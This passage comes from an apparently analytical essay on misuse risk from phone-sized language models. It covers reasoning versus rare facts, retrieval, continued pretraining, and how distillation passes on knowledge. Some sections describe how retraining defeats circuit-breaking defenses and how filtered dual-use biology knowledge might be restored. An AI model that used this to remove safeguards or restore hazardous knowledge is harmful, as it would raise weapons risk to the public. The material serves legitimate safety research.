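The size of the gain depends on the starting point. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training, which would make the gain less than 4 points. The harder tests are more informative. Across six mathematics tests, including GSM8K, training only 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1, about two thirds of the gain from training every weight, which raised it to 55.2.

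The effect was weaker at phone size. In the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, training 16 numbers produced less than a third of the possible gain, while training 504 numbers, about a kilobyte, produced 88% of it. The type of training also mattered. When the 7-billion-parameter model learned by imitating written solutions, training 13 numbers brought it to only 83% on GSM8K, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

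All of these tests are in mathematics, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems during their original training. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance. The experiment is still relevant to phone models because, if reasoning skill can be present but mostly unused, testing a model as shipped may underestimate what someone could get out of it with a little further training.

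However, the 26 trained bytes work only in combination with billions of frozen weights, and the reasoning skill could be spread across a large share of those weights, so the 26 bytes do not measure how much room reasoning takes up. The experiment supports the idea that skill can lie dormant in a model, but it does not show whether that skill can be compressed.

### From reasoning skill to misuse

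Neither of these papers makes an argument about misuse, though some researchers who work on small models consider it briefly. *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025) names the spread of capabilities to bad actors as the one risk its work might increase, and expresses the hope that the benefits of wider access will outweigh it.

The argument that troubleshooting matters to an attacker comes mainly from people concerned with much larger models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that his concern about biological weapons is "not merely fixed or static knowledge". He fears that a model could guide someone of average ability through a complex process over weeks or months and help whenever something went wrong, as tech support does with computers. But he also says that some necessary steps are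 not widely known and that much of the practical know-how isn't available through a web search. His argument therefore requires a model with both skill and rare knowledge, and a phone-sized model may have only the skill.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation can pass on scientific reasoning relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also warns that distillation can pass on strong programming ability without much of the teacher model's safety training, which could increase the risk of cyberattacks. The brief gives no measurements and covers distilled models of every size. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) similarly says of the full-size R1 that better reasoning increases the potential for harm in a model without proper safeguards.

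Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, they wanted to copy Claude's reasoning, tool use and programming skills. Their choice could mean these skills transfer well, but customers also pay for them, and the companies were not building phone models.

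OpenAI researchers take the opposite position in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), writing that many harmful capabilities "come from synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning". Both sides could be right about different fields. Someone attacking a computer system can often inspect it and try things out, while someone working in biology may depend more on facts that nobody can work out by reasoning alone.

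### Contest problems and open-ended tasks

A contest problem includes everything the solver needs except standard methods, and a program can check the answer. VibeThinker's training depended on such checks. A person planning an attack has no such problem statement, may not know which facts are missing, and often can't tell whether a plan is sound until it fails. High contest scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle open-ended tasks.

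*Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) adds that specialist problems require knowledge of a field's procedures as well as its facts. A chemist identifying an unknown substance, for example, follows steps the field has worked out over decades. So some of what looks like reasoning skill is specialized knowledge, which a small model may lack for the same reason it lacks rare facts.

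In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate failures of skill from failures of knowledge. They tested eight models, including Google's phone-sized Gemma 4 E2B and E4B. They interrupted failed solutions partway and had the model continue several times from the same point. If at least one continuation reached the right answer, they called the failure an execution bottleneck, meaning the model could solve the problem but not reliably. If none did, they called it a knowledge bottleneck.

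For knowledge failures, telling the model to double-check its work helped only a little, and a hint from an unrelated problem barely helped. A relevant hint from a much stronger model helped far more. Knowledge failures were also considerably more common in science than in mathematics, as expected if the objection is correct.

The labels are rough, though. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so weak skill can look like missing knowledge. The hints could also have suggested a method instead of a fact. Lee and colleagues show that more thinking often doesn't get a small model to the right answer on science questions, but they don't show that missing facts are always the reason.

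Defenders of the skill view can reply that some real tasks resemble contests. A program either runs or crashes, and an error message often points to the cause, so a model can quickly try again many times. This makes contest programming a better guide to some cyber tasks than to laboratory work, where an experiment may take days and fail for no apparent reason.

### Sound reasoning from false premises

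Small models usually make up obscure facts they don't have, which is another problem for the argument. A model can reason correctly from an invented number and still produce a useless plan.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models answer simple factual questions correctly more often with reasoning switched on, partly because writing down related facts first makes the answer easier to retrieve. But the model has to generate those related facts itself, and some may be false. The benefit also seems to be small for obscure facts, judging by Li's probes.

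*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) finds that reasoning failed to improve some very small models' accuracy on the academic test MMLU, or even lowered it, because it introduced at least as many errors as it corrected.

A model can try to check its own premises. Xu and colleagues had VibeThinker solve each problem 32 times, pick out five important claims from each solution and try to refute them. They gave more weight to answers whose claims survived. This eliminated about half of the errors on AIME26, raising the score from 94.3 to 97.1, but only 9% of the errors on GPQA-Diamond, where the score rose from 70.2 to 72.9. Difficulty explains some of the contrast, since the method eliminated just 18% of errors on IMO-AnswerBench. Still, a model that has learned a false fact is likely to miss the error when it checks its own claims.

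Outside information can expose such an error. A failed test may reveal a wrong assumption, and a user can provide the correct fact from a textbook. However, Lee and colleagues found that smaller models generally gained less from a relevant hint than larger ones did.

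## The view that missing facts can be supplied later

If a model lacks a fact, a user can put a document containing that fact into the prompt. In retrieval, a program finds the document automatically. The user can also train the model further on next-token prediction, using specialist text, which is called continued pretraining. If either method works well, a test of what a phone-sized model can answer at release indicates little about what it could answer later.

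A model given a document only has to read it and keeps nothing afterward, whereas continued pretraining requires the model to learn the facts and store them in its weights.

### Facts from documents

Andrej Karpathy's idea of a small model that looks facts up depends on the first route, and the possible gain is large. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) reports that without documents, Gemma 3 4B correctly answers 4.2% of the obscure questions in SimpleQA, and Qwen3 4B answers 3.1%. Gemma 3 27B, nearly seven times the size of the 4B model, gets 9.5%. But *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which introduces a cleaned-up version of the test, reports nearly perfect scores for leading models that can use tools. If small models used documents equally well, their size would hardly matter for any fact that someone has written down and the user can find.

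O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model can use facts from a field its developers kept out of its training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some, they first filtered out text on dual-use biology. Their filter flagged any document containing two or more terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The stricter version removed every flagged document, 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which kept the ones that looked harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

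The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. They did much worse on WMDP biology questions chosen to prevent guessing from the wording, and scored at about chance in the stricter of two formats.

The team then gave the models an open-book test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The team told it to write questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well, as the unfiltered model did, so filtering had removed the facts but left the models able to use them when the prompt supplied them.

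O'Brien and colleagues point out that supplying the missing facts to a model may matter little for misuse. A person who can search for the passage can read it without the model, so the model probably adds little uplift (the improvement over what the person could do with other resources). The test's design supports this argument, because a non-expert who has the abstract should find the questions trivial. But for the same reason, the test doesn't measure how well a model handles passages that a non-expert can't follow, and a model that could explain those would be more useful.

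### How well small models read

A 6.9-billion-parameter model is about twice the size of a typical phone model, and there is some evidence that smaller models are poor at using text they are given. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave older models passages containing the answers to questions they had failed without help. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 13% of these questions correctly, and the 7-billion-parameter model answered 15%. Adding passages also caused the 3-billion-parameter model to miss 46% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

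These results are probably too pessimistic. Pandey took the passages from a 2% sample of Wikipedia and counted a passage as suitable if it contained the words of the answer. This produced a passage for 76% of the questions, though a sample that small should contain the relevant article for only a small share of them. Many passages probably contained the right year or name by coincidence and didn't answer the question. Leaving out the 15% of passages that looked least relevant barely changed the results, but more than 15% of the passages may well have this problem.

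Newer models do much better in *LMMR* (2026), which tested eight models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters on 7,405 questions that require combining facts from several passages. With retrieved text, Qwen3.5 4B gave exactly the right answer to 57% of the questions, and the 0.8-billion-parameter version to 36%. Of two models with 3 billion parameters, Granite 4.0 Micro scored 54% and SmolLM3 scored 21%. A better retrieval method raised scores by only 1 to 3 points, so training seems to matter more here than model size or retrieval method. The scores include some questions that the models could have answered from memory.

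Studies of scientific and medical text suggest that giving a small model the relevant documents only partly makes up for its size. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) reports that small models with good retrieval approach larger ones on questions whose answers they can cite from papers. They remain weaker at complex reasoning, and long or partly irrelevant documents hurt their performance more. *MedLLM* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. It came within 3 points of a 7-billion-parameter medical model when the question included the relevant passage, but stayed near the level of guessing on exam questions about patients that required medical knowledge. The team had trained it on over 200,000 examples in the same format as the test with passages, so its score there shows that a narrow reading task needs little capacity,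 but doesn't show how well tiny models read in general.

A phone-sized model can often use a fact it is given, but identifying which fact is missing is harder. A novice who doesn't know what a plan is missing can't search for it, and a small model with the same gap may not detect it either. The model may also fail to identify when one paper has superseded another. Documents therefore help most with gaps the user already knows about.

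### Reviving knowledge and teaching it

Continued pretraining can restore knowledge that a model has but doesn't show, or it can teach the model something new. Restoring knowledge takes much less training.

Suppose a developer trains a model to give useless answers to 10,000 questions that it used to answer correctly. A single change that steers every answer on the topic toward nonsense is enough to do this, and the original facts can stay in the weights. Reversing that change brings back all 10,000 facts, including those that the retraining text never mentions. A model that never learned the facts has to learn each one separately, and if they are arbitrary, learning one doesn't help with the next. Each may also need many repetitions, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with their invented biographies.

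*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a shift of this kind. When its models learned new facts, all their answers first moved toward those facts, which hid older ones. In some settings the shift faded once the models had learned the new facts, and they could recall the old facts again without retraining on them. In others the shift kept helping with the new facts, so it persisted and the old facts stayed hidden.

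O'Brien and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for the distinction. They applied a defense called circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of a chosen topic, to a model trained on unfiltered text. When they trained the model further on text unrelated to biology, the defense quickly stopped working. That text can't have taught the model biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. The same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

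In a tougher test, the team trained the filtered models on scientific text closely related to the benchmark. The models' scores stayed low through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defenses, added after the main training, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

Two other teams used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text a model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Among the largest models tested in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which had 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as a model whose medical knowledge had been suppressed. A model trained without individual medical words and phrases needed 13 times as many. This supports the idea that restoring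 suppressed knowledge takes less training text than teaching missing knowledge, though the difference is small when whole documents are left out.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtering offered surprisingly little resistance by this measure. Their filtered model with 1 billion parameters caught up after about 100,000 tokens, the length of a novel. The filter had removed a fifth of the training text, or some 4 billion tokens, and a novel's worth of text can't replace the medical facts in all of that. More likely the model learned how medical papers are written, which helps it predict almost every sentence. The unfiltered model had no such practice before the comparison. (The main result of the paper is a defense. Actively training the model to be worse at medical text throughout pretraining raised the requirement to about 2 million tokens.)

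Low error on specialist text is weak evidence that a model has learned the specialist's facts. During the medical training of Rahman and colleagues' tiny medical model, its uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of choosing among 27 equally likely options to choosing among 14, but it still did little better than guessing on the exam questions about patients.

### What continued pretraining adds in harmless fields

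Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, measured style and knowledge separately. They trained eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and tested them at 18 points during training. An AI judge compared their written answers with those of the original models, and medical exam questions tested their knowledge. The judge's preference reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. The difference is uncertain with so few models, but it fits with other signs that the early improvement was mostly in style, so a partly trained model can sound more expert before it has gained much medical knowledge.

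The gains in knowledge were modest and varied between models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model ended slightly below its starting score on the exams, while the smallest Qwen3 model improved proportionally more than the larger Qwen3 models. Training on billions of tokens of medical text raised accuracy less than moving up one model size would have. After that training, the two smallest Qwen3 models reached only about 85% of the accuracy of the next larger model without it, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models reached somewhat over 92%.

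*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) also found that larger models learned from less text. The team trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on Portuguese text about law, medicine or accounting. At every size, models trained on text from one field did better on that field's exams than models trained on general text. The table shows how much text the smallest and largest legal models used to reach their best results, alongside the amounts from the other experiments.

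| Study | Subject | Parameters | What the model achieved | Training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | Predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.1 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Dual-use biology | 6.9 billion | Scores on proxy questions still low | about 300 million tokens |
| Doll and colleagues | German medicine | 0.5 to 8 billion | 90% of the eventual gain on exams | 3.5 billion tokens (median) |
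| Malaquias Junior and colleagues | Brazilian law | 14 billion | Best result on legal exams | 12.6 billion tokens |
| Malaquias Junior and colleagues | Brazilian law | 1.5 billion | Best result on legal exams | 33.6 billion tokens |

The amounts differ by a factor of more than 300,000, mainly because the teams measured different things. Matching the style of a field takes very little text, while raising scores on its exams takes billions of tokens. A narrow subject should take less than medicine or law, which are broad, but less has been written about it. A specialist literature of 100,000 papers, the example used earlier for storage, contains only around 670 million tokens.

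A model can't have known about events that happened after its original training, so news makes it easier to tell what later training has taught it. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on newer web pages. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions about later events rose by only 1 to 6 points, and the gains were similar whether or not a question came from a page in the training text. The models had probably learned widely reported news but few details that appeared on only one page. Dangerous long-tail facts are more like those details.

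Models that had already seen more text per parameter tended to gain less. This pattern would matter for phone models, which get unusually long training, but six models are too few to establish it. Llama 3.2 3B, a phone-sized model that had seen up to 3,000 tokens per parameter, had the largest gain on the multiple-choice questions.

In the same study, every model's average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of its original level. Knowledge of individual facts was less stable. On multiple-choice questions about events before its original cutoff, Llama 3.2 3B went from wrong to right on 8% and from right to wrong on 11%.

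Doll and colleagues also found no overall loss in their finished models. Mathematics scores had fallen in seven of the eight, but a final step reversed most of the decline. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), specialist training caused little to moderate forgetting, and larger models forgot less. A phone-sized model is therefore at some disadvantage here too.

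Missing facts can be supplied after pretraining, but timing also affects how well this works. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that specialist text helps a model more when it is part of the original pretraining than when the model sees it only later. This advantage remained even when the later training also repeated general text.

### What filtered models say about distilled ones

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are an imperfect guide to a phone model because they were trained on almost none of the relevant text. A distilled model may have been trained on some of it a few times, or distilled from a teacher model that was. The difference may be slight for the rarest facts, because an ordinary small model may lack facts below Gu and colleagues' frequency threshold almost as completely as a filtered model does.

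Facts closer to that threshold may have left partial traces, which further training might strengthen more quickly than it could teach the facts from nothing. An ordinary model also has more of the background, because the deliberately broad filter removed much of the surrounding specialist literature along with the facts on the benchmark. The experiment therefore probably overstates how strongly an ordinary model of the same size would resist retraining. A phone model's smaller size would increase its resistance. O'Brien and colleagues did not test a distilled model of any size.

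The result is also limited because the team trained its unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions. After allowing for guesses, that corresponds to knowing about a third of the answers, so there was only a moderate amount of knowledge for filtering to remove or retraining to restore. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could cheaply run more. The result shows that absent knowledge returns far more slowly than suppressed knowledge, but it doesn't show that retraining can't restore it.

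### Who gains from filling the gaps

O'Brien and colleagues expect collecting the training text to be a bigger obstacle than the computing. They point to the high cost of creating WMDP and suggest that collecting good material could take tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help. The comparison is loose, because much of WMDP's cost presumably went to paying experts to write and check questions, and copying published papers is much cheaper. The hard part is knowing which papers matter and which of their claims are right, and someone who knows that already has much of the knowledge the model lacks.

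Anyone who has assembled the text already has the facts in writing, so the model can add only easier access and explanation. Easier access helps when there are thousands of pages, but an ordinary search program provides much of it. Explanation could help a novice more, since a novice may have a paper and not understand it. But a small model can explain a paper only as well as its knowledge of the subject allows, and continued pretraining improves its style before its knowledge. A novice may be unable to tell a sound explanation from a fluent but wrong one.

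Someone who has the text also has little reason to prefer retraining. A model that reads a document can quote it, and the user can check the quotation, while a retrained model may have learned the fact incorrectly or not at all. Doll and colleagues likewise suggest retrieval from trusted sources where factual precision matters most.

There is more reason to worry about retraining when one person assembles the text and another uses the model. One capable group could assemble the text and retrain a model once, then give it to many people who could never have done this themselves. But the group could just as easily give them the documents, so the extra danger again depends on how well a small model can explain the documents and apply them to a particular problem.

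## Whether distillation passes on rare facts

A large model can store facts that a small one would normally miss, so a small model trained to imitate it might learn some of them. If that happened often, experiments on how much small models learn from text would be a poor guide to how many facts distilled phone models such as Apple's contain.

To test whether distillation passes on rare facts, researchers compare the student with a baseline model of the same size trained on the same text without a teacher. Comparing the student only with its much larger teacher is less informative, because the baseline would also know fewer facts than the teacher. A high overall score doesn't show that the student learned rare facts either. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher's headline score while losing abilities that the score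 barely measures, including coverage of rare cases.

### How an unsure teacher weakens the right answer

Developers can mix next-token training with logit distillation. With S(w) and T(w) again the student's and teacher's probabilities for token w, and w\* the actual next token, the mixed loss for one token is

−(1 − α) log S(w\*) − α Σ T(w) log S(w)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's share. The two parts add up to a single target for each token. For the right token, the target is (1 − α) + αT(w\*), and for any other token it is αT(w). Each training step pushes the student's raw score for a token up or down in proportion to the gap between the target and S(w).

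Suppose the training text gives 1911 as the year a bridge opened, and the student currently assigns "1911" (treated here as one token) a probability of 5%. A confident teacher assigns it 90%, while an unsure teacher assigns it 10%, assigns "1908" 15%, and spreads the rest over other years.

| Training | Target for "1911" | Push toward "1911" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text alone (α = 0) | 100% | 95 points |
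| Half distillation (α = 0.5), confident teacher | 95% | 90 points |
| Half distillation (α = 0.5), unsure teacher | 55% | 50 points |
| Pure distillation (α = 1), confident teacher | 90% | 85 points |
| Pure distillation (α = 1), unsure teacher | 10% | 5 points |

The confident teacher hardly changes the signal, while the unsure teacher cuts it nearly in half at α = 0.5 and almost removes it at α = 1. Pure distillation from the unsure teacher would make "1908" the student's most likely answer, although the text has the right year. If the student already gave "1911" a 30% probability, this training would lower it toward 10%.

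Developers often flatten the teacher's and student's probabilities by dividing the raw scores by a number called the temperature, and give the teacher's part of the loss extra weight to compensate. If the teacher gives the right answer a high probability, training can then push the student toward it more strongly than the text alone would, but a teacher that spreads its probability over many answers still weakens the signal.

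### Early training and mid-training

In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested what this does to real models. They used OLMo-2, a fully open model family, with students of about 1 billion parameters and post-trained teachers of 1, 7 and 13 billion.

The team distilled at two stages. In early training, students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. In mid-training, which many developers now put between pretraining and post-training, students started from a model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained on another 60 billion. Both stages used the same mixture of web pages, reference works, scientific papers, mathematics and instructions, so the mixture can't explain a difference between them.

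In early training, a moderate amount of distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall with every teacher, but larger amounts began to reduce recall. In mid-training, distillation still improved reasoning, but no setting beat ordinary next-token training on recall. The table gives average scores for the students trained with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. Recall is the average score on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all ask open-ended questions. Switch Distillation, explained below, is the team's own method.

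| Student | Reasoning after mid-training | Recall after mid-training | Reasoning after post-training | Recall after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text alone | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| Half distillation | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

The student scored 27.2 on recall before mid-training. Mid-training on text alone added 3.1 points and half distillation added 1.8, so the distilled student still learned facts, but more slowly.

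To find out why, He and colleagues sorted questions from the recall tests into five groups by how widely the teacher spread its probability at the start of the answer. They then checked which facts a student had learned from text alone, without distillation. A fact counted as learned if the student's most probable first token matched an accepted answer. After 4 trillion tokens, the student had learned 67% of the facts on which the teacher was most confident and 5% of those on which it was least confident. So by mid-training, the teacher's guidance was weak on most of the facts the student still had to learn. For the least confident group, half distillation pushed the student toward the right answer about half as hard as text alone did, much as in the bridge example.

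A student that starts from random weights still has to learn all the easier facts, and a confident teacher can speed that up. But even early in training, the distilled student outperformed one trained on text alone only on the two groups of facts where the teacher was most confident. The team did not measure how often each fact appeared in the training text, but rare facts probably belong mostly to the other groups, because models tend to be unsure about things they have seldom seen. If so, distillation improved recall early in training without helping much with rare facts.

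The teachers were also more confident on mathematics and instructions than on general text, which helps explain why reasoning gained so much. When one token was drawn at random from mathematics or instructions and another from web pages or reference works, the teacher's prediction was less spread out for the first token about 74% to 83% of the time, depending on the OLMo-2 model. Four other model families, including Gemma 3, showed a similar but slightly weaker pattern.

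The loss of recall was small, and the experiment provides the least evidence about the rarest facts. The student trained on text alone beat the best distilled student by a statistically significant margin only on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, which has the most obscure questions, both students started at 8.0% and learned little, reaching 8.7% with text alone and 8.4% with half distillation. The 7-billion-parameter teacher scored only 10.6% on SimpleQA, compared with 75.8% on TriviaQA, so it had few obscure facts to pass on.

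A far stronger teacher, such as the Gemini models behind Apple's newest phone models, would predict many more facts with high confidence and could give the student a clear training signal on them. The student would still need enough capacity to store those facts and enough exposure to them in training. A larger teacher also isn't always better. The 13-billion-parameter teacher generally produced weaker students than the 7-billion-parameter one, perhaps because a much larger model is harder for a small student to imitate.

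Half distillation raised the same students' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice academic test, from 43.6% to 49.5% after mid-training, even though their recall on open-ended questions was lower. A distilled model could therefore score higher on a multiple-choice benchmark such as WMDP than a baseline that can recall slightly more facts.

### Using the teacher only where it is confident

Switch Distillation avoids most of the loss by choosing between the teacher and the text for each token. It ranks the tokens in a batch by how widely the teacher spreads its probability. The student imitates the teacher on the 20% of tokens where the teacher is most confident and learns from the text on the rest. In the bridge example, the teacher is unsure of the year, so the student would learn it from the text, and the target for "1911" would go back to 100%.

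With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, this left recall 1 point below text alone after mid-training and raised reasoning by nearly 19 points. Picking the 20% at random instead lowered reasoning by 6.5 points and recall by another 0.8, so the choice of tokens matters. In another variant, the student trained on the teacher's most probable token at the confident positions instead of its full set of probabilities. Recall rose to 30.6, about level with text alone, but reasoning improved less.

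The gap in recall also narrowed after post-training, partly because the baseline lost 2.8 points, compared with 1.6 for half distillation and 1.1 for Switch Distillation, which finished slightly ahead. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) likewise reports that models can recall facts better before they are trained to follow instructions than afterward. Ordinary logit distillation in mid-training therefore seems to make little difference to average recall in a finished assistant of this size.

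These results come mainly from one model family. He et al. repeated the early and mid-training experiments with a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 student, and the results were noisier but showed the same overall pattern.

Distillation can also take place during post-training. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ordinary training on worked examples, using Llama students with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter teacher that had trained on the same examples. Distillation raised average scores by up to 5 points with 10,000 examples, but added almost nothing with all 939,000. With a stronger teacher that had much broader training, the 8-billion-parameter student gained about 4 points even on the full set.

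That fits the idea that a teacher helps when it has learned something the student's training set lacks. But the tests covered reasoning, science questions and following instructions, so the gain could have come from better methods without any new facts.

### Memorized passages

A student might also inherit text that its teacher has memorized. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested this with models from Pythia, an older open family. They trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages. They then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same passages, one to match the teacher's probabilities and the other, the baseline, to predict the text itself. They counted a passage as memorized if a model given its first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly.

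The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student only 0.07%. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that the baseline had not, and the student memorized 18 of those, or 0.9%. The teacher and the baseline had both memorized nearly all the passages that the student memorized.

The bridge example suggests why. Next-token training sets a target of 100% for every token of a passage, however surprising. Borkar and colleagues found that the baseline gave high probability to some passages even though its predictions for them were otherwise quite uncertain. The student stayed uncertain about those passages and did not reproduce them. A higher temperature, which flattens the teacher's targets, reduced memorization further.

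The student also memorized less than the baseline in the OLMo-2 and Qwen3 families, but inheritance was sometimes more common. Passages that only the teacher and student had memorized made up 13% of the OLMo-2 student's memorized passages and 27% of the Qwen3 student's. The Qwen3 teacher had memorized 3.45% of the passages, much more than the Pythia teacher. Judging from the rates in the paper, the Qwen3 student inherited roughly 700 passages, still less than 3% of those that its teacher had memorized and the baseline had not.

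An older and smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *From Teacher to Student*, Singh (2025) distilled a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into smaller versions. The smallest version reproduced 33% of its training answers after ordinary training, but 13% or less after any of three kinds of distillation.

Verbatim memorization and factual recall can change independently. A model may know that Canberra is Australia's capital without being able to reproduce any particular page about Australia, and a single wrong comma fails the 50-token test. A model may also recite a passage but fail to answer a question about it. The memorized passages were unusually easy to compress, which is typical of repetitive text, so there is little reason to expect them to contain many obscure facts. The distilled students also predicted new text slightly better than the baselines did, so distillation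 had not stopped them from learning.

The two are probably closer for a fact that appears in only one document, because the model has no other wording to learn it from. For such facts, the low inheritance rate is some evidence that logit distillation passes on little. The evidence is indirect because the team didn't ask the models any factual questions.

### Training on what the teacher writes

Hard distillation trains the student on text the teacher writes, while soft distillation trains it on the teacher's logits. Borkar and colleagues gave their Pythia teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it write the rest, and trained a student on the result. This student also memorized 0.07% of the original passages, but it inherited 50 from the teacher alone, compared with 18 for the soft version. Once the teacher writes out a memorized passage, the student is trained to give every token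 in it a probability of 100%, as if it were training on the original text.

A developer can also use hard distillation to teach particular facts. In *Distilling Directional Verification*, Seo and Lim (2026) used larger models to choose answers to questions about the children of people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They then trained students with 0.6 billion parameters on the chosen answers, repeating each one several times. When 75% of the chosen answers were right, the student got 74% of the same questions right, and when 91% were right, it got 89%. For these scores, they matched each reply to the closest name on a fixed list. The students repeated the answer from their training more than 97% of the time, whether or not it was true.

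A very small model can therefore learn over a thousand specific facts from a teacher model if a developer deliberately trains it on them. The drawback, as the same experiment shows, is that the small model learns obscure details the teacher made up just as reliably.

Developers often use teacher-written text to teach reasoning instead, as with VibeThinker-3B, and the facts in that text seem to matter little. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. These students were 97.7% as accurate on mathematics tests as students trained on correct solutions. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn how to organize their reasoning. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct facts, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some facts pass to the student. But reasoning solutions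 are unlikely to contain many rare facts from other fields.

### Training on what the student writes

In a newer method, on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its probabilities at each step. The method usually uses a loss called reverse KL, which weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) designed an experiment to separate facts from skill. The facts were entries in random tables, with each entry giving one digit for a pair of digits, so no rule could help a student guess them. The skill was working through branching calculations in the right order. The four students had from 0.6 billion to 7 billion parameters.

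The students learned the skill well from a teacher that had it, solving 79% of calculations with a structure they had never practiced, compared with under 1% without such a teacher. But when the teacher knew extra tables, the students answered only 13% of single questions about those tables.

The reversed loss explains much of the difference. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the student gives it 0.1%, and both divide the rest among the same wrong answers in the same proportions. Ordinary logit distillation pushes the student toward the right answer by about 90 points, while the reversed loss pushes it by about 0.9. The reversed loss steers the student away from its wrong answers but does little to help it find the right one. When Tang and Yang switched to the ordinary loss, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% in a Qwen3 model and from 33% to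 94% in a Gemma 2 model. Whether the student or the teacher had written the training text made little difference.

The 11% understates the transfer, because each question required four table entries and one wrong digit made the whole answer wrong. If mistakes were spread evenly across the digits, the Qwen3 student got about 58% of single digits right, compared with 10% from guessing.

In a second experiment, Tang and Yang used real facts. They trained a teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026 until it answered 85% correctly, then distilled it into a 4-billion-parameter student with the reversed loss. The student gained no measurable knowledge, and its accuracy went from 11.3% to 9.6%. The same form of distillation did pass on some skill from a different teacher, trained on competition mathematics, raising the student's mathematics score from 17.4% to 23.9%.

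### Facts missing from the student's text

A student might learn facts by inferring them from the teacher's probabilities on other material. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) showed that this is possible in very small networks. In their simplest example, a teacher memorized random labels for points on a plane. The student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points and then labeled about half of the others correctly, compared with a third for guessing among the three labels. In another setting, the student recovered every memorized item it had not seen.

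This works because all of a network's answers depend on the same weights. A student given enough detailed output can reconstruct the teacher's whole calculation, including whatever the teacher had memorized. The effect depended strongly on temperature, and at a low temperature the probabilities contained little information beyond the right label. A phone-sized student can't reconstruct the whole calculation of a teacher with hundreds of times its capacity, so the effect probably adds few rare facts to a phone model. Nobody seems to have measured it at that scale.

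### What to expect by stage and method

Logit distillation early in training probably teaches a student model more common facts than training on text alone, but there is little sign that it helps with rare ones. In mid-training, distillation slightly slows the learning of facts, and post-training removes most of the difference. Apple used a teacher only for the last tenth of its 2025 model's pretraining, so mid-training is the closer comparison. He and colleagues suspect that the same trade-off begins in late pretraining, but they did not test this.

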